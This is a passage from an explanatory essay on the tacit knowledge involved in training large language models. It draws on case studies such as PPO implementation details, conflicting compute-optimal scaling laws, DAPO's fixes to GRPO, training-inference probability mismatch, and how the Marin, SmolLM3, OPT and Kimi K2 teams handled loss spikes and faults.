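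The study also shows how much computing power it can take to test interactions. Nine features that can be on or off give $2^9 = 512$ combinations. The team had enough computing power to test all combinations of only four features, even though the networks had just two layers of 64 units each.

Some of the nine features don't apply to language models, which have no joint angles to normalise, so the numbers don't carry over. Worryingly, a reader could easily miss these features. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) opens with a first-year master's student who reads the PPO paper, thinks it looks "pretty straightforward", and soon has his own version balancing a pole on a cart. His success on such an easy problem doesn't show whether he has missed details that only matter on harder ones.

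All nine features were in public code, but readers had to know which version to consult. According to ICLR Blog Track, the official repository had gone through several rewrites that could give different results from the paper. In *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022), Ben Bales similarly says that reinforcement learning results in general can be tricky to reproduce from shared code, because the code contains so many details that nobody has fully explained in words. He compares this to his experience of statistical simulation, where some default settings seem to work strangely well.

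### Two scaling laws that disagreed

PPO was one algorithm tested on toy robots. The next case affected how companies spent their pretraining budgets. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts what will happen in large ones. One important law says how large a model should be for a given amount of computation $C$. If the best number of parameters is $N^*$, then

$$N^*(C) \propto C^a.$$

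The best model size for a given amount of computation grows in proportion to that computation raised to a power, $a$. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated $a$ at 0.88 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at 0.5 in 2022. With a thousand times more computation, the best model would be about 440 times larger by the first estimate but only about 32 times larger by the second. The first estimate influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which turned out to be too large for the amount of text their developers trained them on.

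Both teams were very good and were measuring the same thing. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked out why the teams' results differed by reproducing the first law and then correcting it one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two sets of web text, the exponent was 0.84 before any corrections.

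Kaplan's team had not counted the computation in the model's last layer. This omission hardly matters for a large model, but it misses most of the computation in a very small one. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71.

The next problem was the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team had used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, and many of the small models reached their best point before it ended. Making the warmup proportional to model size brought the exponent to 0.60. Finally, Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size and got 0.50, the same as Hoffmann's team.

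Hoffmann's team had suggested a different explanation, that Kaplan's team hadn't matched the decay of the learning rate (its gradual reduction over the run) to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues tested this and found that it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Their final result used no decay. Hoffmann's team had reason to suspect decay, because it does lower the loss, but they picked the wrong detail in a rival's published method even though they were one of the strongest teams in the field.

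Kaplan's team had published the length of the warmup, and Porian and colleagues point out that the problem is visible in one of the original figures. But nobody knew that the warmup length mattered, so a fuller recipe from Kaplan's team would not have helped.

The experiments also showed that the effect of batch size depends on an optimizer setting called $\beta_2$, which controls how many past steps the training program averages over when it estimates the usual size of an adjustment. The number of steps is roughly $1/(1-\beta_2)$, or 20 when $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Porian and colleagues first left $\beta_2$ at 0.95, and small batches did badly. Small batches give noisier signals and need more averaging, so they did much better when the team raised $\beta_2$. Someone who kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95 and varied only the batch size would have concluded that small batches don't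 work.

Their search for good settings took $2.04 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. They say that, with the experience they gained, they could have found similar settings in $1.44 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about one-fourteenth as many, by using only their smaller models and a simple rule for $\beta_2$.

As Porian and colleagues say, these mistakes matter less as models grow. In a large model, the last layer accounts for a tiny share of the computation, and a warmup of fixed length takes up little of the training run. But people use scaling laws because they can't afford to experiment at full size, so a mistake that only affects small runs can still lead them to build the wrong large model.

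### DeepSeek's method and the missing 17 points

DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025. It also reported that it had applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and that the resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong took the same open model and the algorithm DeepSeek had named, GRPO, and scored 30. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average of its group:

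$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes the answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes the team made to close the gap.

| Change, added to those above it | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit, instead of penalising them | 36 |
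| Clip-higher | Raises the upper limit on the ratio $\rho$ from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, instead of every answer | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions that the model always or never gets right | 50 |

Most of these details matter more than they appear to, as the arithmetic shows. If all 16 answers to a question are correct, every reward equals the average and every $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. As the model improves, this wastes more and more of each batch. Clipping also limits how quickly unlikely words can become more likely. With an upper limit of 1.2, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a word with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. This makes unusual answers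 harder to explore, and the model's answers become more and more alike.

The ByteDance team suggests that DeepSeek's paper may have omitted critical details. If so, these were mostly concealed knowledge that DeepSeek could have supplied in a page or two. Some of the 17-point gap may also come from the data, because the team used its own set of 17,000 problems, and some could even come from the scoring. The gap is therefore an imprecise measure of underdetermination. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) points out that major papers often omit or only vaguely describe the software used to run a model during testing, and that the same model can score differently under different software. Like the physicists with their low sapphire readings, a team with a disappointing score can't be sure that its model is at fault.

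It is also unclear how much each change contributes on its own. The team reports results for adding them in only one order, so the eight-point gain from dynamic sampling is its effect on a system that already had all the other changes.

The team had closed the gap by March, about two months after DeepSeek published, when it reported a higher score than DeepSeek's with half as many training steps. In April, *SRPO* (2025) reported the same score of 50 from a different procedure, which trained on mathematics until progress slowed and then added programming problems. If two teams can reach the same score with different procedures within weeks, good combinations can't be extremely rare, and finding one takes much less compute than 59,049 runs would suggest.

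On the other hand, there is now far more published advice than anyone could test. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) counted 1,598 papers between January 2025 and June 2026 that proposed a general method of this kind for language models. Only 37 of the methods had reached any of the seven open-source frameworks he followed (software packages for running such training), and 13 recent methods were in at least three. Switching each of those 13 on or off would give up to 8,192 combinations, although some of the methods can't be used together.

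The frameworks save newcomers some of this work by leaving out most of the methods, but Pan cautions that a method's inclusion in a framework doesn't show that it is widely used. Large developers don't always adopt the popular methods either. The Chinese company MiniMax tried clip-higher, which is in all seven frameworks, on its 456-billion-parameter model M1 and didn't keep it. A newcomer who reads everything still has to work out which advice applies to their own model.

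### One model, two programs

One recent case involves a choice that hardly anyone knew they were making. Reinforcement learning on a language model alternates between generating answers and adjusting the model's parameters. Engineers usually use separate software for each step because the fastest software for generating text can't do training. Both programs load the same parameters, so they should assign the same probability to every token.

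Yao, Liu and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the software that generates a model's text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. For certain tokens, the generation software gave a probability of 1 and the training software gave 0.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the order of addition among the causes, along with numerical precision and differences in the low-level routines that each program uses.

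This matters because the algorithm assumes that the model it is adjusting wrote the answers. If the probabilities differ, it is in effect training on another model's answers without correcting for the difference. Yao and colleagues proposed weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap to keep extreme ratios from dominating. They report in the conference version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, that this makes training more stable.

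At first it was hard to tell how much damage the mismatch did by itself, because reinforcement learning can collapse for many other reasons. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect by building a writing program that matched the training program to the last digit, then training a 30-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the writing program. With the standard program, the model improved until about step 280 and then got worse, and its reward on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching program, the model kept improving and its reward reached 0.534.

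The team also trained a smaller model with GRPO. Engineers often watch for trouble by measuring how far the new policy has moved from the old one. In one version of the experiment, this measure stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, close to its values in the healthy run, while the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40. An engineer who relied on it would have looked for the problem somewhere else.

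These models are small by frontier standards, and the team had an interest in showing that its own software was needed. But Thinking Machines Lab had found a similar result on a different model. That model's reward collapsed without a correction, and it trained smoothly either with the correction or when the two programs agreed exactly.

The $\pi$ in a published algorithm can stand for probabilities from any program, just as a line in the laser builders' circuit diagrams could stand for a lead of any length. A team whose two programs happened to match closely could have avoided the collapse without knowing why its training was so stable. Collins calls this kind of knowledge unrecognized, and the team would not have mentioned it in any report.

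A detail like this can be very easy to pass on even when it is very hard to discover. The laser builders had needed visits, but this remedy spread in writing. Yao and colleagues posted their finding on 5 August 2025, and by 22 August they could list five training frameworks that had adopted the correction. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends an even simpler remedy, a number format with finer precision, which usually requires changing one setting or a few lines of code.

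Researchers are still working on the problem. The September 2026 paper *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that a correction at each token takes the preceding text as given, although the mismatch also affects which texts the model writes. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a roughly constant part of the mismatch, caused by rounding, from a part that grows when the writing program uses an older copy of the parameters. The two parts need different remedies. Ring-1T's developers tried the correction from Yao and colleagues on their trillion-parameter model but replaced it with one of their own, according to Pan.

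Ordinary users may have the mismatch without knowing it. Pan searched 7,075 public discussions about the seven frameworks and found 48 reports of failed training. In 12 of them, users named the mismatch, and in another 23 they described a collapse without naming any cause.

### Can a rival just copy the code?

Everyone in these cases worked at least partly from a written description. But anyone who ran the official PPO code got all nine features, even without having heard of them. The DAPO team released its code and data, so a reader can use dynamic sampling without understanding its purpose. If a rival obtained a laboratory's complete code, $P(T)$ would contain a single procedure, the spread would be zero, and the rival could copy the training run exactly.

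The same code does not always produce the same output, but this is a weak explanation for why teams following the same recipe get different results. Thinking Machines Lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 said "New York City".

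The answers differed because servers handle questions in batches, and the batch size changes the order of the sums. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines to keep the order the same, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the software took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same idea into SGLang, a popular program for running language models. So engineers can make runs exactly repeatable if they accept slower software.

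Even then, an exact copy needs the same equipment. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list some factors that change the results, including the type of processor and how many processors share a layer of the model. A rival with a different cluster would get a slightly different run. Most of the time the difference would probably not matter, as when a model says Queens instead of New York City. But the mismatch experiments show that tiny numerical differences can sometimes ruin a run, so the rival would have to watch the copy closely. None of these experiments repeated a run at the scale of a frontier model, so it is hard to say how often a copy would fail.

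So the objection is mostly right about a finished run, if the rival also has the same data and hardware. But repeating a run is an expensive way to get a model that already exists. A thief who can take the code and data may well be able to take the trained parameters too, and would then have the model without paying for the run.

A rival who wants to keep up has to train the next model, which will be larger or use different data, so the old settings may no longer be right. Porian and colleagues found that the best batch size and learning rate both change with model size. Some of this can also be written down. They tuned both settings on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted formulas to the results, and used them to choose the settings for a 901-million-parameter model. It reached the predicted loss on the first attempt. This is encouraging, but the increase in size was only eightfold,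 and they checked only the pretraining loss. DeepSeek had published formulas for the same two settings. The two teams nearly agreed on batch size, but their learning rates differed by a factor of two to three.

The invented recipe with ten choices gives an idea of what the rival would still be missing. Suppose the stolen code has the best value for all ten at the old scale, and that three of them need to change at the new one. An engineer who knows which three can try all 27 combinations. The rival knows only that up to three are wrong. He has to consider every way of changing none, one, two or three of the ten choices:

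$$1 + \binom{10}{1} 2 + \binom{10}{2} 2^2 + \binom{10}{3} 2^3 = 1 + 20 + 180 + 960 = 1{,}161.$$

At $10,000 a run, that costs $11.6 million instead of $270,000. The code has still saved him a great deal, because without it he would need all 59,049 runs. How much the difference matters depends on how many settings need to change from one model to the next, which laboratories rarely publish.

If the rival gets the code for two successive models, he can compare the two versions and see which settings the laboratory changed. He still won't see what its engineers tried and abandoned, or why, unless they kept a record.

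## What do engineers decide during a training run, and can a log record it?

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that teams have released complete logbooks of their training runs only "on rare occasions". It cites the one Meta released in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3.

Some later teams have explained more. Hugging Face's playbook describes how the team trained SmolLM3, including the mistakes. Marin, an open project at Stanford, runs its experiments in public and writes a retrospective after each large run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for which the Allen Institute for AI released the training logs and every checkpoint. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a more conventional report but covers a far larger model.

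| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | What went wrong | What the record doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 300 billion planned | Over 100 restarts after hardware failures, and repeated divergence | What caused the divergence |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | Three faults at launch, then a restart after 1 trillion tokens | Whether the last fault had skewed the earlier trials |
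| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | Loss spikes, then an abandoned final stage | Whether better settings would have prevented the spikes |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion in the main stage | Crashes, which the team's account of costs includes only in the total time | How much time each crash cost |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | No loss spikes, according to Moonshot | How many spikes its new method prevented |

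### Small trials and which of them to trust

Before a large run, engineers have the results of many small ones. Hugging Face's rule is to start from a proven design and never change anything without testing that it helps. Engineers still have to decide which changes to test, because the tests take a lot of computing time. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, trials and debugging for SmolLM3 used over 160,000 processor-hours, more than half as much as the final run.

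Engineers also have to interpret the results. A published study had recommended that code make up a quarter of the training text, because it seemed to improve other abilities too. When Hugging Face tried this, the model's English scores fell noticeably. With 10% code, the scores were no better than with none, but the team kept the 10% because it wanted a model that could program, a choice that depended on the model's purpose and could not be made from English scores.

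Marin reached the opposite kind of decision about z-loss, a small penalty that discourages the model from producing very large numbers. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1 4B* compared runs of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* concludes that z-loss "seems not harmful" and that the team will use it. This decision breaks Hugging Face's rule if the rule is read literally, but it is sensible. Small models rarely become unstable, so a small trial can show that a safeguard against instability does no harm but can hardly show that it helps.

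The same index contains this verdict on learning-rate schedules: "Cosine is best. High LR is important. WSD isn't terrible." A cosine schedule lowers the rate along a smooth curve over a fixed number of steps, while WSD holds it constant for a long time and then lowers it. Someone who read only the verdict would have picked cosine, but Marin used a WSD-style schedule for its 32-billion-parameter model. A good reason to use one is that the team doesn't have to fix the length of the run in advance, so it can change its plans while the rate is constant.

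Teams have turned some of this judgement into procedure. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models guess at random on some tests, and that on others the differences between models are too small to tell from noise. The Olmo team grouped similar tests, developed substitute measures for small models, added questions to the noisy tests and dropped some tests, where an experienced engineer might have learned to ignore such scores. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) likewise describes a framework for making pretraining decisions based on how well each choice scales.

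Engineers can also use small runs to predict the loss of a large one. In spring 2026, Marin published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model had a lower loss than predicted. Because the team published its prediction first, it could not have chosen a formula to fit the result.

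But trials can be falsely reassuring, because a trial reveals a problem only if it lasts long enough for the problem to appear and somebody measures the right thing. Marin had trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial without QK-Norm, a component that keeps attention scores from growing too large. Both were stable, so the team also left QK-Norm out of the 32-billion-parameter model, and that run became unstable after about 70,000 steps. Moonshot did see the problem in a trial. Before training Kimi K2, it measured the attention scores in a 53-billion-parameter model, and they quickly passed 1,000.

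### How Hugging Face found four faults

Hugging Face began training SmolLM3 on 384 processors. Within hours, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply. The engineers listed what had changed since the trials: the dataset was larger, the run was longer, and some hardware might have deteriorated. The drops coincided with slow disk reads, which they traced to a shared storage system that was running out of room and moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. They copied the dataset onto every machine and kept a spare machine with its own copy.

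The drops continued, so the engineers ran the program on one machine at a time. They got the same drops on every machine, which ruled out a hardware fault. When they cut the planned length of the run from 3.2 million steps to 32,000, the drops became smaller. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps. They replaced that program with one they had used for their previous model.

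Replacing the slow program restored the speed, but the loss was now noisier. This "rang a bell" because the team had found a shuffling bug a few years earlier. The new program read long documents in order, so one bad code file could fill a whole batch. The slow program had mixed the text better, and the engineers lost this benefit when they removed it, much as the Fogbank engineers lost a useful impurity. Another team could also have found the cause, but would have had less reason to check the shuffling first.

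After the engineers fixed this, the run went smoothly for two days and the loss kept falling. But at about 1 trillion tokens, the new model was scoring worse than their previous one had at the same stage, even though the previous one had only 1.7 billion parameters. They suspected tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several processors, because it was one of the few things they had not tested separately. They trained a small model with and without it and found that the software was giving every processor the same random starting numbers. They fixed the bug with a couple of lines of code within a day of noticing the poor scores.

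The earlier trials at 3 billion parameters had also used tensor parallelism, so comparing them with one another could not have exposed the bug. The engineers noticed it only because they could compare the run with saved checkpoints of an older model. A team training its first model has no older checkpoints of its own, but it can now use those from a project like Olmo 3. A public forecast like Marin's could serve the same purpose.

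Faults may not show up in scores either. During post-training, members of the Hugging Face team chatted with intermediate versions of the model and found that their code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) from the training data.

### Loss spikes, from restarts to rules

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss. Sometimes the loss comes back down within a few steps, and sometimes it keeps rising, which engineers call divergence. An engineer watching the curve has to decide whether to wait or intervene before knowing which will happen.

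Meta's engineers had to make this decision while their hardware kept failing. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months, all because of hardware. That is nearly two a day on a cluster of 992 processors. These restarts took work but fairly little judgement. The engineers tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Other large runs have had the same trouble. The run described in *LLM360 K2* (2025), which trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 processors, had hardware problems almost every week.

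Divergence was harder to deal with. The OPT engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, but they had to choose which one. They looked for one where the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps tiny numbers from rounding to zero, was still at least 1. They also wanted the signals in the model's last layer to shrink after the restart instead of growing without limit. Engineers can read the loss scale from a log, but the second condition depends on what happens after the restart.

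The team also tried other remedies. They lowered the limit on the size of the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each parameter, and this helped early in training. They also switched to a simpler optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters), but switched back when progress soon stalled. Zhang and colleagues describe the signs that accompanied divergence but do not establish its cause. They also plot the learning rate that the team actually used, which is useful because it shows many abrupt changes that do not appear in the smooth planned schedule.

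Google's engineers had a simpler workaround for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model they also described in 2022, and anyone can follow it without knowing why loss spikes happen. According to *COPUS* (2026), they saw about 20 spikes, and each time they went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had triggered the spike. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the spikes occurred even though the engineers were already limiting the gradient.

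Not every large run needed so much attention. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a model almost exactly the size of OPT-175B. That model had one spike during training and quickly recovered by itself. The developers say they had to intervene less than comparable projects did. Each team trained only one model of this size, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to skill and how much to luck.

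By 2025, some teams had automated part of the decision. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce test scores to nearly random. Ling's developers think spikes usually come from a particular combination of data and optimizer state, which would explain why skipping the data can work even when nothing is wrong with it. When their software detects a spike, it skips the update and returns the data to a later batch at random. They found that this helped, but spikes were hard to eliminate completely.

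Engineers can now explain some spikes exactly. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each adjustment by a running average of past gradient sizes. *COPUS* describes a system that increases the batch size and the learning rate during training. Just after an increase, the running average still reflects the old gradients, so the adjustments are too large until the average adapts. Engineers who know this can expect a short spike and leave it alone.

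### From Marin's failed remedies to Kimi K2

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run shows how much people can disagree about a loss curve. Recovery from hardware interruptions was nearly automatic, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). But the loss had many more spikes than in the team's earlier runs. Because the project was public, outsiders could see the curve, and some told the team the run was doomed while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Marin explains in a separate report on the spikes that it continued because the loss recovered quickly each time and the model was far ahead of the team's other models for the same amount of computation.

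The team tried to stop the spikes anyway. Gradients usually had a size of about 0.2, and much larger ones often came just before a spike, so at around step 56,400 the engineers lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. When this didn't work, they found that unusually large parameter updates came before the large gradients. At around step 72,200, they began limiting updates that were more than two standard deviations above the recent average.

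Setting the limit at two standard deviations was a judgement. A stricter limit would catch more dangerous steps but also interfere with more healthy ones. If update sizes followed a bell curve, about one ordinary step in 44 would exceed the two-standard-deviation limit. The team also accidentally switched the filter off for several thousand steps, and thinks this may have made the later trouble worse. Luca Soldaini, one of Olmo's developers, suggested skipping the bad steps altogether, as Olmo's code did.

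At step 80,000, the spikes became unavoidable. The engineers rebuilt the optimizer's stored averages from the last good checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps. They then tried Muon, a newer optimizer, but the loss eventually began to climb. They returned to step 80,000 and added QK-Norm. The loss rose at first but recovered after about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared.

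Marin's retrospective says that the Olmo team and Google DeepMind, among others, had already reported publicly that QK-Norm helps. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Olmo team's paper, had a chapter on pretraining stability. Marin's engineers had considered QK-Norm but decided they didn't need it. Adding it later fixed the run, but they point out that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might have saved the original design.

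Moonshot wanted to use Muon because it learns more from each token than Adam does, but found that Muon made attention scores more likely to explode. Attention compares a query $q$ from one token with a key $k$ from another, and gives the pair a score of

$$S = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each. The model turns these scores into weights using an exponential, so a token with a score 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight. Moonshot says that scores above 1,000, like those in its trial, usually make training unstable.

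QK-Norm wasn't an option because Kimi K2 uses a form of attention that never writes out its keys in full when the model is running. Moonshot instead developed QK-Clip, which looks at the largest score $S_{\max}$ in each attention head (one of many comparisons the layer makes in parallel). If the score exceeds a limit $\tau$, the program calculates

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}.$$

In ordinary attention, the program then multiplies the parameters that produce the queries by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and does the same for the keys. For example, if the largest score is 400 and the limit is 100, $\gamma$ is 0.25, so the program halves both sets of parameters and the score falls to 100. It leaves the other heads unchanged, because only a few heads have exploding scores. Kimi K2 needed some changes to this method because its heads share part of their keys.

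The largest score in the full run soon reached the limit of 100, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of the training steps without further adjustment. Moonshot claims that the run had no loss spikes, and supports this with an unsmoothed plot of the loss at every step except the very beginning. The claim is believable, but a proper test of QK-Clip would need a second trillion-parameter run without it. The smaller trial shows that high scores were a real danger, but not how many spikes the full run would have had without QK-Clip.

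QK-Clip also deals with only one cause of spikes, and researchers are still looking for alternatives. *Musec* (2026) tested a different way of stabilising Muon, using small models. Moonshot's method was the slowest per step in those tests because of its additional clipping, but by a few percent at most. Still, a problem that once required people to rewind a run repeatedly now has remedies that a newcomer can copy from a paper.

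### Whether to continue or start again

Hugging Face's engineers restarted SmolLM3 from scratch because many of its parameters had started with the wrong values. Without a restart, they expected the finished model to be about as good as their previous one, despite costing almost twice as much to train. They could afford to discard the training already done, which covered 1 trillion tokens of an 11-trillion-token run.

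Marin's run failed after 2.7 trillion tokens, on a model more than ten times larger than Hugging Face's. Starting again would have wasted nearly 30 times as much computation as Hugging Face's restart. Marin instead kept the trained parameters and added QK-Norm to the model. This worked, although a model trained with QK-Norm from the beginning might have been better.

The Marin team later threw away part of the run. In the final stage, it lowered the learning rate and added better data. The resulting model was strong on most tests, but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The engineers found that some test problems had gotten into the training data. Normally this raises a score, but the training copies used a different format, and the model had become much worse at the standard one. An engineer who checked for contamination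 only when scores were suspiciously high would have missed it.

The training loss also shifted abruptly near step 190,000 and never went back. The loss on separate test text didn't change, so the engineers concluded that the training data had changed and the model was still stable. They already suspected their shuffling method, which chose the item at position

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

from a dataset of $N$ items, where $x$ counts the items so far. Suppose $N$ is 1,000, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0. The program reads items 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on, and needs over 300 picks to get through the dataset once. If similar documents are next to each other, the model sees long runs of similar text.

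The team repeated the whole stage, training on another 1.07 trillion tokens with a better shuffle and different mathematics data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on a programming test rose from 29.3 to 42.7. The engineers also added Python code partway through, so we can't tell from these results how much each change contributed.

Engineers have choices to make at the end of a run even when nothing has gone seriously wrong. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 twice in parallel on 100 billion tokens of midtraining data, merged the resulting models, and used tests to decide which checkpoints to keep. They estimate that the process took 56 days from the start of pretraining and would cost $2.75 million at market prices. They note that these figures mostly cover applying a recipe they had already chosen, and don't include major changes or new research ideas.

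### What a complete log still lacks

A checkpoint preserves the state of the computation thoroughly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the contents of one for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. Almost all of its roughly 2 terabytes are the parameters and two running averages for the optimizer. A tiny additional file holds the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator and the configuration. Engineers can resume training from this checkpoint, but it doesn't record why they thought the run was worth resuming.

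A rival lab can't just repeat the interventions in a log either. If it trains a similar model on different hardware, small numerical differences could make its loss spikes occur at different steps, and lowering the learning rate at the step where Meta did would then be pointless. The lab needs to know what Meta's engineers saw and what would have made them act differently.

Marin's record documents engineers' decisions unusually well because it includes the remedies that failed. Collins asked physicists to report how hard a result had been to get, and this record comes close to that. A team whose first three remedies fail can learn from Marin that the run may still be recoverable. But even this record can include only the options that somebody tried or wrote down. It would probably not mention an idea that an engineer dismissed in a few seconds because it had failed at a previous job.

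Public checkpoints partly make up for the options missing from a log, because outsiders can try those options themselves. LLM360 explains in *K2 Spike 2* that it released checkpoints from its loss spikes, with normal ones for comparison, so that others could study a poorly understood phenomenon. Anyone with enough computing power can start from these checkpoints and test a remedy the original team never considered, and could learn things the original engineers didn't know.

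Engineers can also write down their reasons for confidence, but these are easy to distort afterwards. Marin's retrospective attributes the decision to leave out QK-Norm to "some hubris". Before the run failed, the decision rested on two stable trials and the apparent success of Llama 3, which seems quite reasonable. Marin also warns that it wrote the retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model after the run, and that the account may contain minor inaccuracies. Engineers could avoid some hindsight bias by recording what they expect, and how sure they are, before each intervention, as Marin did when it published its predicted loss.

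It is less clear that experienced engineers can reliably tell which anomalies matter. The Hugging Face team quickly found the right cause because it remembered an old bug, but this is one success, and the team chose to report it. Outsiders who looked at Marin's loss curve disagreed about whether the run was in danger. Some of them may have had better judgement than others, or they may all have been guessing. A fair test would be to have engineers predict the outcome of many spikes from the curves alone, then compare their predictions with what happened.

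### Sorting the examples by Collins's five kinds

| Kind | Example from the runs | Why the sorting is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Moonshot left the beginning of Kimi K2's loss curve off its plot | It said so openly, and the missing part may be unimportant |
| Mismatched salience | Marin began skipping bad steps only after Soldaini suggested it | The method was already in Olmo's public code |
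| Ostensive | An engineer learns from example curves which spikes look harmless | The distinction between narrow and wide spikes puts some of this into words |
| Unrecognized | Hugging Face's slow data program had been shuffling the text well | The team had met a shuffling bug before, so it may have forgotten the point |
| Uncognized | No clear example | Engineers can write down only what they are aware of doing |

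Some of the most expensive problems don't belong in the table. Nobody at Hugging Face knew about the bug in the random starting numbers, even tacitly, and once the engineers found it, they could explain it completely. Marin's decision about QK-Norm doesn't fit well either, because the team had read the relevant advice and judged that it didn't apply.

The empty row is only weak evidence that the fifth kind is unimportant, because these records come from the engineers. To find things they do without knowing how, an observer would have to sit with them during a run, as Collins did with the physicists in Glasgow, and compare what they do with what they log.

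## How much of the closed laboratories' advantage could be tacit?

During a training run, engineers use judgement that their logs don't fully record, but we can't infer from this how much that judgement contributes to a closed laboratory's advantage. The laboratory may be ahead mainly because it has more processors than its rivals, better data, or methods it could describe in a page but keeps secret.

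### Four sources of advantage

It helps to sort the possible sources by what a rival would need in order to catch up.

| Source | Example | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A bigger cluster and the electricity to run it | Money |
| Artefacts | Cleaned training data, test suites, software that keeps a cluster running | Copying |
| Withheld methods | What to do with answers that run over the length limit | Publication |
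| Tacit skill | Knowing which small trials to trust | Practice, or people who already have the skill |

Collins would class a withheld method as concealed knowledge, one of his five kinds of tacit knowledge. But publishing the method would end the advantage at once, so "tacit skill" here covers only the other four kinds.

One piece of work can belong in several rows. Suppose engineers spend a year reading samples of web text and adjusting a filter until the text it keeps looks right. The filter and the filtered text are artefacts, and a rival who copies them benefits from the engineers' taste. But he'll lack that taste when he needs to filter a new kind of text for his next model.

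An experienced engineer's knowledge would also protect her company less against a rival with plenty of spare computing power than against a poorer one, because the richer rival could pay for the trial runs she knows she can skip.

### Compact secrets and engineering know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to stop a company's methods from leaking. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding compute, raw data, trained parameters and anything already public. The definition includes both withheld methods and tacit skill, so a claim about the value of "insights" could be about either.

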